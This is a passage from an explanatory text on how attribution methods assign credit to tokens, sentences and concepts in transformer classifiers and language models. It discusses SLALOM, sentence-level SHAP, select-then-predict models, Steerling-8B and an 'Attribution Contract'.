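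The method fails when the two values are equal. If a and b each give 2, the pair also gives 2, whatever the weights. The analyst then has to pair each of them with a token of a different value. If every token has the same value, the output never varies, and no query can reveal the importances. Nearly equal values make the calculated weight sensitive to small errors. With values of 2 and 1.99, an error of 0.001 in the pair's output shifts the weight by 0.1.

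For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, |V| single-token queries give the values and |V| − 1 two-token queries give the importance gaps, for a total of 2|V| − 1. A text with 19 different tokens needs 37 queries, while querying every subset of its tokens would take more than 524,000. The queries are ordinary short texts, unlike the inputs in the earlier proofs about learning attention from queries.

### Checking the assumed form

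Recovery is guaranteed only if the classifier has SLALOM's form, and the minimum set of queries is a poor test of whether it does. These queries give exactly as many equations as unknowns, so SLALOM can perfectly fit the single-token and pair outputs of a classifier with a different form.

Sometimes the pairs do reveal the problem. In the earlier example, "not" gave −0.2, "good" gave 1 and "not good" gave −1. A weighted average must lie between the values it averages, so no weights can produce −1. SLALOM therefore cannot represent a word that reverses another. In this example, the formula gives "good" a weight of −0.67, which makes the logarithm in the next step undefined.

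Other checks require extra queries. SLALOM ignores word order, so swapping two words should leave the output unchanged. Testing longer texts is a stronger check. Suppose a third token, c, has a value of 0 and the same importance as b. In a text containing all three tokens, the weights are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the output should be 7/6, or about 1.17. If the classifier gives 0.3, the roles measured in pairs don't hold in longer texts.

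### Recovery and removal experiments

Leemann and colleagues tested recovery on data where the true scores were known. They generated texts of up to 30 words whose labels followed a SLALOM model, trained transformers on them, and fitted a new SLALOM model to each transformer. The typical error in the recovered scores was between 0.03 and 0.13, depending on the architecture and the number of layers. These errors were small compared with the variation in the true importances, whose random component alone had a standard deviation of 0.5. But the transformers had learned from data that followed the assumed rule, and it is not known whether real reviews follow it.

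The fit was looser on the artificial data with additive labels. SLALOM approximated a two-layer BERT with a mean squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.28 for a linear model. For a two-layer GPT-2, the errors were 0.22 and 0.25, so the second number per token helped little.

Fitting SLALOM to the minimum set of queries is numerically unstable, so for real reviews they used two other procedures. One fits SLALOM to random pairs of words from the text, and the other fits it to copies of the text with up to five words deleted. The table gives average comprehensiveness as the highest-ranked tokens are deleted (higher is better), averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and the time needed to explain one text.

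| Method | IMDB | Yelp | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, fitted to word pairs | 0.852 | 0.801 | 2.0 |
| SLALOM, fitted to deletions | 0.866 | 0.687 | 3.8 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 | 3.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 | 11.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.172 | 0.247 | 0.02 |

SLALOM matched SHAP on IMDB but not on Yelp. Its clearest advantage was in predicting how much the classifier's output would change. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens, the version of SLALOM fitted to deletions predicted the new output with up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. LIME was also fitted to deletions, but SLALOM has twice as many parameters per token, which may account for part of the gap.

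To rank tokens for the deletion test, they combined the two numbers into one score, v × exp(s), and described it as proportional to the change in the output as a token fades in or out. Their derivation gives αᵢ(vᵢ − F) for that change, which isn't proportional to v × exp(s) and can even have the opposite sign. In "slow start, superb ending", the combined score of "ending" is positive, but the derivative is 0.2 × (1 − 1.3) = −0.06. The same fitted model may therefore give a better ranking.

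A good score on the deletion test is also weak evidence that the assumed form is right. Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM to a network with no attention layer, whose only input was weighted word counts. SLALOM scored 0.960 on the test, ahead of LIME at 0.948 and SHAP at 0.802. The researchers still advise using SLALOM only on models known to have attention-like behaviour.

SLALOM can suggest useful experiments even when it fits a classifier imperfectly. For a BERT film-review classifier, it gave high importance and strongly negative values to words such as "anyway", "somehow", "maybe" and "surprised". Leemann and colleagues then made four small edits to a review, including adding some of these words, which changed its classification from positive to negative while leaving its content essentially the same. Running the classifier on the edited review confirmed the weakness, whether or not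 SLALOM described the whole classifier correctly.

### Explaining sentences instead of tokens

Constraints on the explanation or the model can also narrow the range of attributions that fit the output. For example, wider value vectors make attention weights identifiable in a small transformer. A simpler option is to score fewer units, such as sentences instead of tokens. If a 179-token review has ten sentences, completeness leaves 9 free dimensions for sentence scores, compared with 178 for token scores.

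In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used Kernel SHAP to compare sentence-level and token-level attributions on four transformers and three datasets. They calculated sentence scores by removing whole sentences, and measured agreement between two explanations by the overlap in their top 25% of sentences or tokens. The table shows how many points higher the median overlap was for sentences than for tokens, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each range covers the four transformers.

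| Dataset | Two classifiers trained from different starting values | Repeated SHAP runs on one classifier |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 5 to 22 | 62 to 67 |
| Medical abstracts | 9 to 17 | 25 to 65 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 to −4 | 12 to 36 |

Repeated runs agreed better on sentence scores than on token scores in every case. Zafar and colleagues' software has a budget of slightly more than 2,048 samples, which covers every subset of sentences in a text of up to 11 sentences and leaves little room for sampling error. When they added up existing token scores within each sentence, the totals often varied more between runs than the token scores did. The improvement therefore comes from querying the classifier with fewer, larger units of text, not from grouping token scores afterward.

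Agreement between retrained classifiers improved on two datasets and worsened on Wikipedia articles. Part of the improvement may come from a higher overlap by chance. Two random selections of one sentence from four overlap by 25% on average, compared with about 14% for two random selections of a quarter of a long list of tokens.

Zafar and colleagues also asked people to label texts with 10% of the words highlighted, either as whole sentences or as separate tokens. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 87% without highlights to 84% with sentences and 80% with tokens. On Wikipedia articles, where the task was to recognise promotional writing, accuracy was 62% without highlights, 65% with sentences and 61% with tokens. The paper describes sentence explanations as significantly more effective, but neither difference in accuracy between sentences and tokens was significant at the paper's corrected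 threshold.

Sentence-level explanations are less detailed than token-level ones. "Slow start, superb ending" is one sentence, so a sentence-level explanation assigns it the entire output without showing how each of its four words contributed. Sentences can also interact, as when one cancels the praise in another, and the analyst must then still choose how to divide their joint effect.

### Selecting a few tokens before predicting

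In a select-then-predict model, the predictor network receives only the few words that a selector network picks, so it is practical to query the predictor on every combination of them. Suppose the selector keeps "superb ending" and the predictor is the attention network from the running example. "Superb" alone gives log odds of 3, "ending" alone gives 1, and the pair gives 2.43. The weight of "superb" is therefore (2.43 − 1)/(3 − 1), or about 0.71, so three runs recover both tokens' roles in the predictor.

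However, the full review had log odds of 1.3. The selector dropped "slow", which was evidence against a positive verdict, and the explanation omits it. The constraint can reduce accuracy, because the predictor can't use any word that the selector misses. It also makes training harder, because keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no gradient.

The main remaining ambiguity is why the selector chose those words, since it could be signalling the class through its choice, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. Redundancy is also a problem, because in "superb acting, brilliant script", a selector limited to one word could pick either adjective and lead to the same predicted class. Deleting an unselected word and rerunning the selector and classifier can show whether that word influenced the selection.

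### Building the sum into the model

Developers can also build a network whose output is a sum of parts with assigned meanings. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described such a language model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The parts of its sum represent concepts, such as a topic or a tone of writing, rather than input tokens.

Just before the output layer, the model splits its hidden state into three components. One is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000 with human-readable labels. Another is a weighted sum for unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score (logit) for any next word y splits in the same way:

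logit of y = known part + unknown part + residual part.

The split is exact and requires no sampling. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each logit, so an analyst can list them all.

Known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the three parts, on average. That figure overstates how much a person can understand, because there are three times as many unknown concepts as known ones and the unknown ones have no labels. Removing the residual would raise the figure to 100%, but doing so hurt the model's performance too much in the developers' tests. Training penalties also influence how the model divides its hidden state, so another training run could split the same logit differently. A concept's vector may also carry information that its label doesn't cover.

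The design adds about 4% to the parameter count at this size and requires concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of training text. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Training those models took 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. In smaller experiments with matched designs, adding the module only slightly changed the relationship between computation and performance.

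The analyst still needs a token attribution to find out which input words activated a concept or raised a logit. The developers use integrated gradients with a mask token as the baseline. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so its training inputs included masks, which removes one objection to this baseline. But integrated gradients also use points between the mask's embedding and the word's embedding. The paper describes this path as made up of states the model was trained on, although only the two endpoints occur in training.

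### Stating the question in an Attribution Contract

Where several answers remain, an explanation can at least specify which question it answers. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every attribution state five things:

- the score it explains, such as a logit or a probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the target output, such as a class, a word or a whole answer
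- the process that generates the output
- the inputs eligible to receive credit.

The need is most obvious for models that write text, because each word they produce becomes an input for the next. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", an explanation of "noir" may give most of the credit to "Le chien est", which helps predict the next word. If only the prompt can receive credit and the French words stay fixed, the credit goes mainly to "black". Reading the first explanation as evidence that the prompt hardly mattered is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

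Nguyen measured the difference on 120 factual questions, using integrated gradients and OLMoE, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. When every token could receive credit, the model's own earlier words received 29% and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Fixing the generated words and crediting only the prompt changed how the prompt's tokens ranked. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

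Changing the score had a similar effect. Rankings for a word's logit and its probability had a correlation of 0.62, and those for its probability and log probability only 0.47. The same issue arises in a two-class classifier, even though its probability and log odds always rise and fall together. Plain gradients rank the tokens identically for both, but integrated gradients can rank them differently because the ratio between the two gradients changes along the path from the baseline.

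Whether token scores add up to the change in output can depend on what is held fixed. OLMoE's choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the integration path, and gradients don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change, but it fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of subnetworks fixed. For the base version of Steerling-8B, the gap was 18% with 256 steps from an all-zero baseline, so even a model with an exact sum over concepts can have token scores that don't add up in practice.

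The rankings were still useful when the gap was large. When Nguyen deleted the highest-scoring tokens, OLMoE's attributions beat random rankings for 91% of target words, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the attributions performed. Completeness and success under deletion are separate properties, and a contract helps an analyst decide which one to test.

The choice of what to hold fixed matters even for classifiers, which Nguyen treats as the simple case, with one output, the input features eligible and nothing held fixed. In "slow start, superb ending", the effect of "ending" changed sign when the attention weights could readjust. With a contract, the reader would know which effect the heat map shows.

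The contract would still allow several answers because its five items don't include the attribution method or a rule for representing an absent word. Two analysts who agree on the same contract for "not good" could disagree about the sign of the attribution to "good" if one represents an absent word by deleting it and the other by masking it.
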